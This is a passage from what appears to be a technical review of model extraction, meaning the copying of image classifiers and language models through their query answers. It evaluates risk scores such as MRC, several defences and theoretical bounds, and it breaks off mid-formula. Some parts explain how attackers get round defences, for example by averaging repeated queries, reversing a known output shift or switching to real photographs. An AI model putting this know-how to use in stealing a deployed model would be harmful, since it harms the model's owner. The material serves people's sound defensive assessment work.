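The first two rows also bear on the dispute over whether a victim's accuracy indicates its extraction risk. In the SecurityNet experiments, a ResNet-18 surrogate did worse against more accurate victims. Here a ResNet-18 surrogate did better against them, so fidelity can rise with the victim's accuracy even when the surrogate has a different architecture. Three victims are too few to show how often this happens.

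The owner should measure fidelity on images like those customers send, whatever images the attack used, because testing on the attack's kind of images can overstate or understate fidelity. When the victim was the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, surrogates trained on generated images agreed with it on 92.94% of other generated images but only 77.28% of CIFAR-10 test images. Surrogates trained on CINIC-10 agreed with it on 77.88% of other CINIC-10 images and 89.64% of CIFAR-10 test images.

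Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers and made several recommendations that also apply to an owner's private tests. The report of an attack should state whether the victim and surrogate were pre-trained. Only 7 of the papers did this for the victim, and 18 for the surrogate. Any labels the attacker uses to tune the surrogate should count towards the query budget. The standard test set should stay intact, because results on part of it are hard to compare with other people's.

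They also advise reporting both accuracy and fidelity. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compared six attacks on language models under matched conditions and found that none was best on every measure. The attack with the lowest fidelity nearly matched the best task accuracy. Even a stolen model with high fidelity may differ from its target in ways that matter, so *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) also compares stolen models with their targets on fairness.

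### Is the reference attack strong enough?

Zhang and colleagues took the correct answer for each pair in their ranking test from a single reference attack, whose result they treat as the maximum extraction risk. Against ResNet20, however, a surrogate with the same architecture and all 50,000 training inputs reached a fidelity of only 81.35%.

If the owner trained a second ResNet20 on the correct labels and it matched the victim's accuracy of 90.94%, the two models would agree on at least 81.88% of test images (90.94 + 90.94 − 100). The surrogate's agreement with the victim was lower than that even after 50,000 queries. The same is true for 11 of the 16 CIFAR-10 victims.

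The attacker doesn't have the correct labels, but a well-trained victim gives nearly all of its own training images the correct label. The surrogate's poor result therefore probably comes from how Zhang and colleagues trained it. They gave most surrogates half as many passes through the data as their victims and used a basic optimiser at its default settings, which in PyTorch means no momentum. Their training choices may have lowered the victims' accuracy too, since a ResNet20 they trained for a separate experiment in the same paper scored 93.30%.

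*Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports much better copies. An existing attack, ActiveThief, reached 94.25% fidelity on a CIFAR ResNet when given the victim's architecture, initial parameters, training images and optimiser settings. Three of the paper's authors also worked on MER-Inspector.

Xiao and colleagues went further by combining DFME, the attack from *Data-Free Model Extraction*, which generates its own inputs, with MEBooster, their method for improving a surrogate's training. MEBooster uses some queries to estimate the victim's early weights, makes the surrogate five times as wide as the victim, and then fine-tunes it on all the data the attacker has collected. With 50 million queries, the surrogate of a ResNet18 reached 98.99% fidelity. The worst-case attacker in the theory has no query limit and so could run this attack.

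The result also contradicts a claim by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber that the victim's accuracy limits the fidelity of a copy. Their evidence is that surrogates learn a victim's correct answers much better than its mistakes. The best surrogate of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch matched 98.44% of the victim's correct answers and 21.13% of its wrong ones. But Xiao and colleagues copied a victim that was only 90.13% accurate with 98.99% fidelity, so the copy must have reproduced most of the victim's mistakes. The limit seems to apply to attackers who send ordinary photographs but not to those who can query the victim with millions of artificial inputs.

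A weak reference attack understates the risk and can also make a score look more accurate than it is. If surrogates stop training too early, their fidelity depends partly on how quickly each architecture learns, and a score could rank the models well just by tracking learning speed.

An owner can guard against this in two ways. One is to train every surrogate until its fidelity on a separate set of validation images stops rising, and to check that it beats an independent model trained on the correct labels. The other is to run a much stronger attack on a few of the victims. On CIFAR-10, DFME with MEBooster took Xiao and colleagues about 43 hours per victim, compared with about three for DFME alone, so few owners could run it on a whole collection. If the stronger attack ranks those few victims in the same order as the weaker one, the owner can have more confidence in the weaker attack. The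 order hardly matters, though, if the stronger attack copies all of them with about 99% fidelity.

### Repeats, held-out models and baselines

Xiao and colleagues average five trials of each attack. Repeating an attack lets the owner judge which differences in fidelity are large enough to rank. If surrogates of the same victim vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average of three has a standard error of 0.29 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.41 points. The owner therefore can't reliably rank two averages that differ by less than about 0.8 points.

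By that standard, 15 of the 120 CIFAR-10 pairs in Zhang and colleagues' results would be ties. Twelve of these are among the 27 pairs within a family, where MRC performs best. The owner should decide in advance how to treat ties. The simplest rule is to leave them out and report their number.

Averages are better than maxima for ranking victims, although the formal definition of extraction risk uses the maximum. The best of five runs tends to be higher than the best of three, so an owner who uses maxima must give every victim the same number of runs.

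Holding out whole families matters because a score can fail suddenly on a new kind of architecture, as MRC did with LeViT. An owner who had tested MRC only on convolutional networks would have had no warning of this failure before using it on a transformer. The literature offers little help, since Oliynyk and colleagues found that none of the 47 papers studied vision transformers or other leading recent architectures, and only eight used CIFAR-100 as a target.

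To hold out a family, the owner fits any comparison network without it, then tests the network on pairs that include it. Repeating this for each family in turn uses all the data. The owner can hold out datasets in the same way. A score that involves no fitting still has settings, such as the number of samples in MRC, and the owner shouldn't use the held-out models to choose them.

A score earns its cost only if it beats simpler predictors on the same pairs. These are the obvious ones to include:

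- **The victim's accuracy**, which most owners already have.
- **The number of parameters.** On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.15 between size and fidelity, so treating the larger model as easier to copy would get about 57% of pairs right.
- **The architecture's name**, with wider networks counted as easier to copy and deeper ones as harder.
- **A small attack.** With CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 surrogate, 1,000 queries put the three victims in *Attackers Can Do Better* in the same order as 45,000 queries did. With generated images, the two budgets gave opposite orders.

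### How many models the test needs

Suppose an owner wants to show that a score ranks 90% of pairs correctly and not just 85%, which is the record of some simpler rule. By the usual standards, the test should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when the true rate is 85%, and an 80% chance of finding it when the true rate is 90%. For independent pairs, the number required is:

n = ((1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.05)² ≈ 363

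Pairs are independent only if they share no models, so 363 independent pairs would require 726 models. If every model is paired with every other, 28 models form 378 pairs, but these are not independent because each model appears in 27 of them.

The true requirement is between these two figures. A formula for the variance of Kendall's coefficient that allows for the overlap gives about 73 models if scores and fidelities follow a two-dimensional bell curve. With three surrogates per model, that is 219 attacks. If each attack took 2,980 seconds, the time Zhang and colleagues needed for their largest network, all of them would take about 180 hours, plus the time to train the victims.

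Even 73 is optimistic, because it depends on the models being unrelated draws, and real models come in families. It also depends on the 85% being known. If the owner measures the simpler rule on the same pairs, the comparison depends on the pairs where the score and the rule disagree. If, for example, the score alone is right on 10% of pairs and the rule alone on 5%, the number of independent pairs needed rises from 363 to 469.

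Zhang and colleagues trained 16 models on each dataset. For a 90% score tested on that many models, the same formula gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so results from one such dataset couldn't separate 90% from 85%. Showing that a 90% score beats guessing takes only about seven models. A small company can therefore find out whether a score beats guessing, but will rarely be able to tell which of two good scores is better.

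To estimate a 95% interval for a real result, the owner can resample the models. With 16 models, they draw 16 at random with replacement, recalculate the share of correct pairs (leaving out any model paired with itself), repeat this a thousand times and report the range of the middle 95% of results. Resampling the pairs instead would make the interval too narrow. If the owner wants to predict performance on new families, they need to resample whole families, which is useful only with more than a handful of families.

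### Adversarial training as a test of MRC

An owner might also judge a defence by computing a score before and after applying the defence. Zhang and colleagues propose this use for MRC and tried it with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They altered each training image in three small steps chosen to increase the model's error, then trained the victim on the altered images.

MRC rose and fidelity fell for all three ResNets, as the theory predicts, but the size of the rise in MRC did not predict well how far fidelity fell. For ResNet20, MRC quadrupled, from 0.00353 to 0.01418, and fidelity fell by 4 points, from 81.35% to 77.37%. For ResNet32, MRC rose by a slightly smaller factor, but fidelity fell by 7 points.

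The larger problem is that the victims' accuracy also fell, by 10 to 15 points (from 90.94% to 77.59% for ResNet20). Less accurate victims in these experiments usually had less faithful copies, so accuracy alone would have predicted the direction of the change. The result therefore can't show whether adversarial training makes a model harder to copy or only makes it less accurate.

Fidelity can fall without the attacker's surrogate getting any worse. Suppose that, instead of using adversarial training, the owner kept the original ResNet20 but returned a random wrong label for about 15% of inputs, always the same one for a given input. The service's accuracy would fall to about 77.6%, the same as with adversarial training. A surrogate as accurate as before couldn't predict the random labels, so its fidelity would fall to about 70%. Judged by fidelity, random errors would be a better defence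 than adversarial training, even though a surrogate that was still 80% accurate would now be more accurate than the owner's service.

A fair test of the defence would compare the adversarially trained model with an ordinary one of the same accuracy. The owner could stop ordinary training when accuracy reached about 77.6%, then attack both models and compute MRC for each. If the attack on the adversarially trained model achieved lower fidelity, and that model had the higher MRC, the score would reflect a difference between the models that accuracy can't.

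### Norm enlargement

Xiao and colleagues designed a defence, Stochastic Norm Enlargement, that costs much less accuracy. It builds on a theoretical result that a network becomes harder to recover from its answers as the norms of its weight matrices grow. At each pass through the data, the owner picks a few layers at random and trains on:

usual loss + φ / (sum of the norms of the chosen layers' weights)

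The extra term shrinks as the norms grow, so training favours large weights. φ controls the strength of this effect, and Xiao and colleagues set it to 5. The defence lowered accuracy by 1.48 points on Fashion-MNIST and 1.78 points on CIFAR-10.

The paper's abstract says that the defence lowers fidelity by up to 58.81%, but the largest fall in its results is 64.81 points. The effect depends heavily on the attack:

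| Dataset | Attack | Fidelity without defence | Fidelity with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | DFME with MEBooster | 94.32% | 29.51% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ActiveThief | 78.07% | 65.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | DFME with MEBooster | 98.99% | 88.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAZE with MEBooster | 82.54% | 65.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | ActiveThief with MEBooster | 87.86% | 85.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | ActiveThief | 83.54% | 83.39% |

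DFME and MAZE generate their own inputs, while ActiveThief uses real photographs. On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered plain ActiveThief's result by only 0.15 points. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the theory behind the defence holds only for synthetic data. An attacker who learned that a service used the defence could switch to photographs, so the headline figure is weak evidence of how well it works against a well-informed attacker. In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues call for guidelines for testing extraction defences, similar to those in research on adversarial examples, where testing against attacks adapted to the defence is standard.

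Xiao and colleagues didn't compute MRC for the defended models. A rise in MRC would have been hard to interpret, because larger weights can raise it without changing what the model does. ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales the output of each layer to a standard size. Doubling the weights just before this step leaves the model's answers unchanged but halves the gradients with respect to those weights. If nearly all of the kernel came from such weights, MRC would almost quadruple, unless the eigenvalue threshold limited the rise.

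The adjusted score, which corrects for the kernel's scale, would barely change in this case. An owner assessing norm enlargement with a score should use the adjusted one.

### Defences outside the model

Many defences change the service around the model, not the model itself. The service might round its probabilities, add noise to them, return only labels or limit each customer's queries. The owner computes MRC from the model's weights and unaltered outputs, so the score is the same with or without these measures and can't show whether they help.

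Putting the altered outputs into the formula wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the service adds fresh random noise to each probability, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Random changes fit the kernel badly, so MRC would rise. But an attacker could cut the noise to 0.02 by sending each image 25 times and averaging the answers. MRC doesn't account for this reduction in noise or the extra queries it requires.

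The owner has to test such defences by attacking the whole service. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber tested two defences that changed about 1% of the labels, one by altering inputs and the other by altering outputs. In most cases, the surrogate's performance fell by no more than 1%. Two defences that alter probabilities did somewhat better in Xiao and colleagues' tests, cutting plain ActiveThief's fidelity on CIFAR-10 from 83.54% to 81.21% with one and 79.16% with the other. Both worked better than norm enlargement against that attack, but an owner comparing the three by MRC would see no benefit from either.

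*DivQAT* (2025), which presents a defence for networks that store their numbers at low precision, reports four useful measurements. It gives the surrogate's error and its rate of disagreement with the victim to measure the attacker's success, and the defended model's own error and the average change in the probabilities customers receive to measure the effect on the owner's service. Reporting all four would show the weakness of the random-label defence, because disagreement would rise while the surrogate's error stayed the same and the owner's error grew.

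### Training a model to raise its score

Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers could look for defences that work by raising MRC. The most direct way would be to reward a high MRC during training. But the evidence linking MRC to fidelity comes from models that were not trained to have a high MRC, and the link may not hold in models that are.

Training makes whatever change raises the score most easily. It could enlarge weights that come before a normalisation step, or make the model more confident, which increases the output change without altering any label. It could also make the outputs erratic on the 400 images used to compute the score and leave outputs on other images unchanged. These changes would hardly affect an attacker who has other images.

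Some of these tricks are easy to detect. The owner can compute the adjusted score on images not used in training and divide it by the size of the output change. If MRC has tripled but this second score has barely changed, the defence probably raised MRC by exploiting the formula. If both have risen, the owner still needs to attack the defended model and an undefended one of equal accuracy, using at least one attack designed with knowledge of the defence.

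## When a ranking is not enough: guarantees against every attacker

MRC can help an owner decide which of two models is probably easier to copy, but some owners need a guarantee against every attack. For example, a bank that licenses a fraud detector might have to promise its partners that no customer can rebuild it with 10,000 queries. To support this promise, the bank needs a lower bound on the attacker's error that holds for every way of choosing queries and training a copy. The upper bound behind MRC isn't enough, because it only limits how large that error can be.

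### A lower bound for a very simple model

For example, a model might receive a number between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" if the number is at or above a secret threshold, which the attacker has to guess. If inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the fidelity gap is the distance between the guess and the true threshold.

Ten queries give the attacker ten yes-or-no answers, which can form only 2^10 = 1,024 different sequences. Any fixed method of attack can therefore produce at most 1,024 different guesses. If every threshold is within a distance e of one of these guesses, the guesses cover a total length of at most 1,024 × 2e, which must be at least 1, the length of the full range. So e is at least 1/2,048, and every method misses some threshold by about 0.05% of the range or more. Binary search, which halves the remaining interval with each query, never does worse than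 this, so the bound can't be improved. Statisticians call this value the minimax error, the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve.

The bound applies to "some threshold" because no theorem can guarantee an error for one known model. An attacker who guessed that model at the start would copy it perfectly without sending a query. A guarantee therefore has to cover a class of models, any of which might be the victim, and the owner has to argue that their own model isn't one of the easy ones to copy.

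The same counting gives a leakage budget for a real network. ResNet20's 272,474 parameters take up about 8.7 million bits at 32 bits each, and a label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits. An attacker who had to identify every parameter from labels alone would therefore need at least 2.6 million queries.

An owner can do this calculation today, but it is of little use for judging fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues' attack reached 88.79% fidelity against a CIFAR-10 model with 250 queries. Even if each answer had contained ten 32-bit probabilities, the attacker would have received only 80,000 bits. A faithful copy needs much less information from the victim model than an exact one, partly because the attacker's own images supply so much information.

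### What protection costs honest customers

The threshold model is easy to copy because every answer is correct. A service can make copying harder by altering some answers, but this also harms honest customers. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) proposes a way to measure both effects. For a service that returns labels, the "server's utility" is the share of answers that match the original model, and the "adversary's utility" is the copy's fidelity to that model. Each pairing of a defence with an attack gives one point on a plot of these two utilities, and a set of points forms an adversary-benignity curve. Below the plot's 45-degree line, customers get better answers than the attacker's copy would give.

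In one example, a service with a linear classifier altered its answers with a sine wave. The service was right 86% of the time and the attacker's copy 92%, so the defence did more harm to customers than to the attacker. With a gentler wave and an attacker whose queries fell mostly on one side of the decision boundary, the service was right 98% of the time and the copy 90%.

They also prove a result about a defence that lies exactly on the 45-degree line. Suppose a yes-or-no service answers at random in a region containing 20% of inputs and correctly everywhere else. Half of the random answers are right, so 90% of all answers are correct. Suppose also that an alternative model gives the opposite answer to the true model throughout the region and the same answer outside it. The attacker's data fit both models equally well. An attacker who picks the true model gets a fidelity of 100%, and one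 who picks the alternative gets 80%, for an average of 90%. Each percentage point of protection lowers the accuracy customers get by one percentage point.

Xian and colleagues prove this for attackers who choose the model that best fits the answers, but the argument extends to every attacker whose only information about the model is its answers. The service's answers follow the same distribution whichever of the two models it holds, so no set of queries, however large, can tell the two apart. Any copy can agree with only one of the two models on each input in the region, so its average fidelity to the two can't exceed 90%.

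The argument is weakest where it assumes that the alternative model is as plausible as the true one. If the service classifies photographs, the alternative labels cats as dogs throughout the region, and an attacker can rule it out by looking at a few of the pictures. The owner of a deep network can easily return random answers in some region, but can't easily show that the attacker has no other way of knowing the right answers there.

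An earlier defence, the boundary differentially private layer, works in nearly this way. It flips labels close to the decision boundary with a probability just under one half. Xian and colleagues plotted its published results. After 1,000 queries, the service was about 90% accurate and the copy about 62%. As queries rose to 20,000, both accuracies moved towards 80%. Against other defences, attackers can do better than the 45-degree line. When Xian and colleagues optimised the attacker's queries for a model that tells handwritten 2s from 8s, nearly all the plotted points lay above the line.

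### Model Privacy

Ding later worked on a more general theory with two other statisticians. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) call their framework Model Privacy. The owner specifies a class F of functions that contains the model, and a defence M that decides how to alter the answers. The attacker has a query strategy Q and a learning algorithm T. The privacy level after n queries is:

PL_n = min over Q and T of [ max over f in F of the expected loss between f and the copy ]

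As in the threshold example, the attacker chooses the best method available and then has to use it on the model in the class where it works least well. A service that returned pure noise would have a high privacy level but would be useless to customers. Wang and colleagues therefore compare defences only at the same utility loss, which is the average difference between the answers a customer receives and the correct ones.

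One of their main theorems concerns models that output a number, with squared error as the loss. It assumes that:

- each input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1;
- the attacker and honest customers both send a batch of independent random queries from the same distribution, which leaves no part of the input space nearly empty;
- the model belongs to a Hölder class, so its outputs at two inputs differ by at most C times the distance between them raised to the power α, where α is at most 1.

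If the service adds independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each answer, then against an attacker free to use any learning algorithm:

PL_n ≍ (σ²/n)^(2α/(2α+d))

The symbol ≍ means that the two sides shrink at the same rate, up to a constant factor. The formula holds if σ² is at least of order n^(−2α/d). That order is also the privacy level when there is no defence and the attacker spaces the queries out in advance. A companion theorem shows that no other query strategy can improve the attacker's rate against independent noise.

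Wang and colleagues also analyse noise that is correlated across long runs of answers. The errors then average out slowly, which adds a term σ²n^(−γ) to the privacy level. Here γ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ means stronger correlation.

The table gives the values of these formulas for the simplest case, a model with one input (d = 1) and a limited slope (α = 1). The noise variance is 0.01, γ is 0.2, and the unknown constants are set to 1.

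| Defence | Attacker's squared error, 1,000 queries | Attacker's squared error, 1,000,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000001 | 0.000000000001 |
| Independent noise | 0.00046 | 0.0000046 |
| Correlated noise | 0.0030 | 0.00064 |

Both kinds of noise give customers a squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1. After 1,000 queries, the copy's typical error is about 0.02 with independent noise and 0.05 with correlated noise. In both cases, the attacker's copy is more accurate than the service that customers pay for.

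These figures show how the error shrinks, but they aren't guarantees because the theorem doesn't specify the constants. To get a guaranteed limit, an owner would have to work out the constants from the proof and justify a value of C for their own model.

A larger problem is that the bound is uninformative for deep networks. For CIFAR-10 images d is 3,072, so with α = 1 and no defence the privacy level shrinks as n^(−2/3072). Going from one query to 50,000 reduces it by less than 1%, and halving it takes about 10^462 queries. Image classifiers can be copied with far fewer queries, because the bound depends on the worst function in a very large class, and that function is too irregular to resemble any trained network. An informative bound would need a much smaller class that still contains the owner's network, and such a class is hard to describe.

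### Defences against a known learning algorithm

The owner can do better if they know how the attacker learns. An attacker might, for example, use k-nearest neighbours, which predicts the output for an input by averaging the answers to the k closest queries. Wang and colleagues prove that if the service adds the same constant to every answer, this attacker's error stays on the order of the utility loss no matter how many queries they send, because averaging can't remove an error that all the answers share. No other defence with the same utility loss achieves a better rate against this attacker.

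A defence called Order Disguise protects even better against an attacker who fits polynomials. It alters the answers to resemble a polynomial of higher degree, so the attacker's usual method for choosing the degree picks one that is too high. Wang and colleagues tested five options, including no defence, on the quadratic (2x − 1)². With no defence, the attacker could recover the quadratic from 20 queries. Only Order Disguise gave the attacker a larger error than customers.

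They applied the same idea to a hate speech detector trained on 159,566 labelled sentences. If a query and a human label each cost one cent, the labels would cost over $1,000, but a copy made with $10 of queries reached 90% of the original's performance. Their defence, Misleading Shift, finds the most common class among the queries and adds a constant to its log-probability. The resulting copies labelled almost everything as that class.

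This protection works only if the attacker does not adapt. Suppose a sentence has an 80% probability of being toxic and the service applies a shift of 2 towards "normal". The customer sees a probability of about 35%. An attacker who guessed the size of the shift could reverse it and recover the 80%.

Order Disguise and Misleading Shift also require the service to collect a whole batch of queries before answering any of them, but most services answer each query as it arrives. Wang and colleagues leave the best defence against sequential queries as an open problem.

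### Extraction as active learning

An older line of theory concerns how many queries an attacker needs. In active learning, an algorithm reduces labelling costs by choosing which examples a person should label. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, point out that an attacker also chooses which inputs to have labelled, with the victim model providing the labels. Any active learning algorithm that can make up its own inputs is therefore also an extraction attack that uses the same number of queries.

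An attacker who chooses queries may need far fewer of them than one who queries at random. Finding the threshold in the earlier example to within 0.1% takes about 1,000 random queries but only nine with binary search. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted a nearly exact copy of a 64-input linear classifier using only the labels from 900 queries. Those queries would cost nine cents at Amazon's price of $0.0001 each.

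They also show why random errors are a poor defence. Suppose that the service flips each yes-or-no answer with probability ρ, where ρ is less than one half. The attacker can send every query many times and take the majority answer. If an attack needs q queries without the defence and fails with probability at most δ, then with the defence it needs:

8q ln(q/δ) / (1 − 2ρ)²

and its chance of failure is at most 2δ. For q = 900, ρ = 0.4 and δ = 5%, this comes to about 1.8 million queries, or $176. In their experiment, an algorithm designed for noisy labels needed only 36,546 queries, or $3.65. The service would be giving customers the wrong answer 40% of the time to raise the price of a copy from nine cents to less than four dollars.

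A service could prevent the majority vote by always returning the same answer to the same query, but the defence would still fail against attackers who never repeat a query. Wang and colleagues studied such attackers, who send random inputs to a linear classifier, and found that the copy's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n whether or not the service flips labels at a fixed rate below one half. This is because correct answers to other queries outweigh the flipped ones.

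Moving the classifier's decision boundary has a much better theoretical guarantee. Wang and colleagues prove that if the move makes a share U of answers wrong, the privacy level stays on the order of U for any number of queries. But this guarantee again depends on the worst model in the class. Suppose that inputs can fall anywhere in a square and that every model's boundary passes through the same corner. One model answers "no" only in a thin sliver that covers 5% of the square. Moving its boundary can hide the sliver completely, so the service always answers "yes" and no attacker can find the sliver's edge. Another model divides the square along the diagonal. If the service moves that boundary enough to change 5% of the answers, its direction is still visible, and an attacker who knows that it should pass through the corner can slide it back. The owner of this second model therefore gets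 almost no protection, even though the theorem holds for the class.

### Does a useful model always leak enough?

*SoK*, a survey of machine learning governance by Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021), goes further and concludes that extraction is inevitable, because any reasonably accurate model leaks information that makes it possible. The majority-vote result supports this for yes-or-no services that are right more than half the time on every input, provided that an attacker could learn the model without the defence. Extraction can still require many queries, and copying Jagielski and colleagues' specially constructed networks exactly would take an astronomical number. A service can also stop leaking information in some region by answering at random there, but this makes it less useful.

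Shafran and colleagues argue that if attackers could copy complex models with a couple of thousand queries, active learning should be able to train such models with as few labels. But active learning research has produced less impressive results, which they take as another sign that attackers succeed mainly because of their own data.

Learning theory also supplies lower bounds on the number of queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote one for attackers who learn from random examples. If the victim's error is ν and the copy's error may exceed it by ε, then for any learning algorithm there is a distribution of data that requires on the order of:

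d(ν + ε)/ε²

examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. For deep networks, d is usually at least as large as the number of parameters. ResNet20's error was 9.06% and its copy's was 19.73%, so using the number of parameters for d gives about 4.7 million examples. Zhang and colleagues' attacker needed only the 50,000 training images. The bound describes the hardest possible data, and photographs of cats and lorries are much easier.

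### Budgets for each customer

An owner can also try to limit what each customer learns. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) describes a service that makes a customer's computer solve a puzzle before the customer can read an answer. The puzzle gets harder as the estimated leakage to that customer grows, but the answers stay just as accurate. The estimate comes from PATE, a privacy method in which several models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each answer. The vote reveals little about any one part of the data when it is nearly unanimous, and more when it is close.

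An owner can compute this estimate for a deep network today, but it measures what the answers reveal about the training data, so a limit on the estimate doesn't imply a limit on fidelity.

*QUEEN* (2024) instead limits the number of unaltered answers that a service gives to queries in a sensitive region. One of its theorems relates the copy's error to this number. Another gives a lower bound on any adaptive attacker's error in reconstructing the original predictions from the altered ones. However, this bound covers only answers already given, and a copy can be faithful on new inputs without recovering the original predictions exactly. Any budget per account also assumes that the owner can tell which accounts belong to the same attacker. This can be hard when there are many accounts, and Anthropic reported about 24,000 fraudulent ones.

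### Defences that only watch queries

Some services monitor customers for suspicious queries instead of altering the model's answers. Karchmer (2022) asks when this could be provably secure. A detector is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers before they can copy the model. If a detector allows only queries that resemble those of honest customers, an attacker has to learn the model from such queries. The model is safe if that is computationally infeasible.

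This condition fails for most image classifiers, because training on ordinary photographs labelled by the victim already produces good copies. Karchmer also proves that, if learning parity with noise (a well-known problem in cryptography) is sufficiently hard, no efficient detector can be both complete and sound even for models simple enough for a small decision tree to represent. The proof uses attacks whose queries no efficient test can distinguish from honest ones.

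### Training against simulated attackers

An owner can also train a model to resist copying. The owner repeatedly trains simulated copies on the model's answers and adjusts the model so that the copies do worse while customers still get accurate answers. To turn the result into a guarantee, the owner has to show that real attackers' copies would do about as badly as the simulated ones.

Rademacher complexity can bound one part of the gap, the difference between the copies' average loss on a sample and their loss on the whole distribution of simulated queries. Another part can be bounded using the Wasserstein distance, which is the minimum average distance that inputs from one distribution must move to match another. If moving an input by one unit changes a copy's loss by at most L, its average losses on the two distributions differ by at most L times the Wasserstein distance.

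Suppose the simulated copies have an average loss of 0.4 and L is 0.5. If real queries are 0.2 away from the simulated ones, the loss on real queries is at least 0.3. At a distance of 1, the lower bound is −0.1, which is uninformative. L can be very large for deep networks, as adversarial examples show, so the bound is informative only for attackers who closely resemble the simulated ones. It may not cover an attacker with a new architecture or training method at all.

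### Comparing the guarantees with MRC

MRC requires less knowledge of the attacker than most of these approaches and uses the owner's actual network, but it supports only a ranking.

| Approach | Inputs needed | Claim supported | Attackers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRC | The model before and after training, and some training data | A ranking of similar models, based on experiments | Those similar to the attackers in the experiments |
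| Counting bits | The number of parameters and the format of the answers | A minimum number of queries for exact recovery | All who rely on the answers alone |
| Random answers in a region (Xian and colleagues) | An equally plausible alternative model | A limit on average fidelity over the two models | All who know nothing else about the right answers |
| Independent noise (Wang and colleagues) | A function class and a noise level | The rate at which the worst-case error shrinks | Any learning algorithm and query strategy |
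| Defence against a known algorithm (Wang and colleagues) | The attacker's algorithm and, for some defences, the whole batch of queries | An error that stays high for some model in the class | Those who use that algorithm and don't adapt |
| Active learning (Chandrasekaran and colleagues) | The query complexity of the model class | A number of queries that is enough to copy the model | One successful attacker, so it can prove danger but not safety |
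| Honest-answer budget (*QUEEN*) | A sensitive region and reliable customer identities | A limit on reconstructing altered answers | Adaptive attackers within the budget |
| Query detector (Karchmer) | A sound detector and a model that is hard to learn from honest queries | Security under a computational assumption | Those with realistic computing power |
| Simulated attackers | Simulated copies, L and the distance to real queries | A minimum loss for the copy | Those close to the simulation |

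## Estimating the risk for language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, so it works like a classifier with tens of thousands of classes that runs hundreds of times to produce one answer. An owner could compute model recovery complexity (MRC) for such a model in principle, but the calculation is far too large in practice. MRC also assumes an attacker who has little in common with the people who copy language models.

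### The size of the kernel matrix

The kernel matrix behind MRC has one row and one column for every combination of sample and output. The table compares Zhang and colleagues' default of 400 samples on a ten-class model with 400 next-token predictions by a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary.

| | 10 outputs | 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 4,000 | 40 million |
| Entries | 16 million | 1.6 million billion |
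| Storage at 4 bytes per entry | 64 megabytes | 6,400 terabytes |
| Relative time to find the eigenvalues | 1 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

The time grows roughly with the cube of the number of rows. If the small matrix took one second, the large one would take about 32,000 years.

Even that covers only one token per sample. With 400 answers of 500 tokens each, the matrix would have 20 billion rows, and for a model with 7 billion parameters it could not be inverted. The owner could use a single output in place of all 100,000, but nobody has shown, even for image classifiers, that this shortcut preserves a ranking.

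Even with a faster kernel calculation, MRC would not describe the usual attacker on a language model. Its theory assumes that the copy starts from the victim's own initial parameters and has to learn everything that training changed. Someone copying a language model usually starts from a capable pretrained model of their own and wants particular skills. That model needs to learn only what the victim does better, which differs from one attacker to the next. A company whose model already writes good Python gains little from the victim's Python, whatever the victim's MRC is.

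### Agreement between free-text answers

Fidelity is also hard to define for free text. "The meeting is on Tuesday" and "It's on Tuesday" mean the same thing, while adding the single word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* measures the student's task accuracy separately from its similarity to the teacher. It measures similarity with BERTScore, which compares two texts by how close their words are in meaning. The benchmark also includes DuFFin, a method for detecting whether one model derives from another. With three extracted students and four unrelated models, DuFFin's result was equivalent to scoring the student higher than the unrelated model in only 2 of the 12 possible pairs, which is worse than guessing.

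Another approach measures how well a tester can tell the student's answers from the teacher's. Suppose a tester attributes 70% of the teacher's answers to the teacher, but also 40% of the student's. The tester's advantage is the difference, 30 percentage points, and a perfect copy would reduce it to zero. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) found that distillation reduced this advantage for the testers it tried, but warns that the result depends on the tester. The tester could be a program trained to recognise the teacher's style, a comparison of meanings or a check of which requests each model refuses, and a low advantage for one doesn't imply a low advantage for the others. An owner therefore has to choose which behaviour matters before measuring how well a copy reproduces it.

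### A scaling law for distillation

The nearest substitute for a fidelity prediction comes from research on training small models efficiently. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fitted a formula that predicts a student model's quality from the teacher's quality, the student's size and the number of training tokens. The study used 697 training runs, with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured values.

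The measure of quality here is cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2.00 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 2.18 to about 11.3%.

Write L_T for the teacher's loss, N for the student's number of parameters and D for the number of tokens it trains on. L_0 is the loss that the same student would reach by training on D tokens of ordinary text, without a teacher. With the fitted coefficients filled in, the law is:

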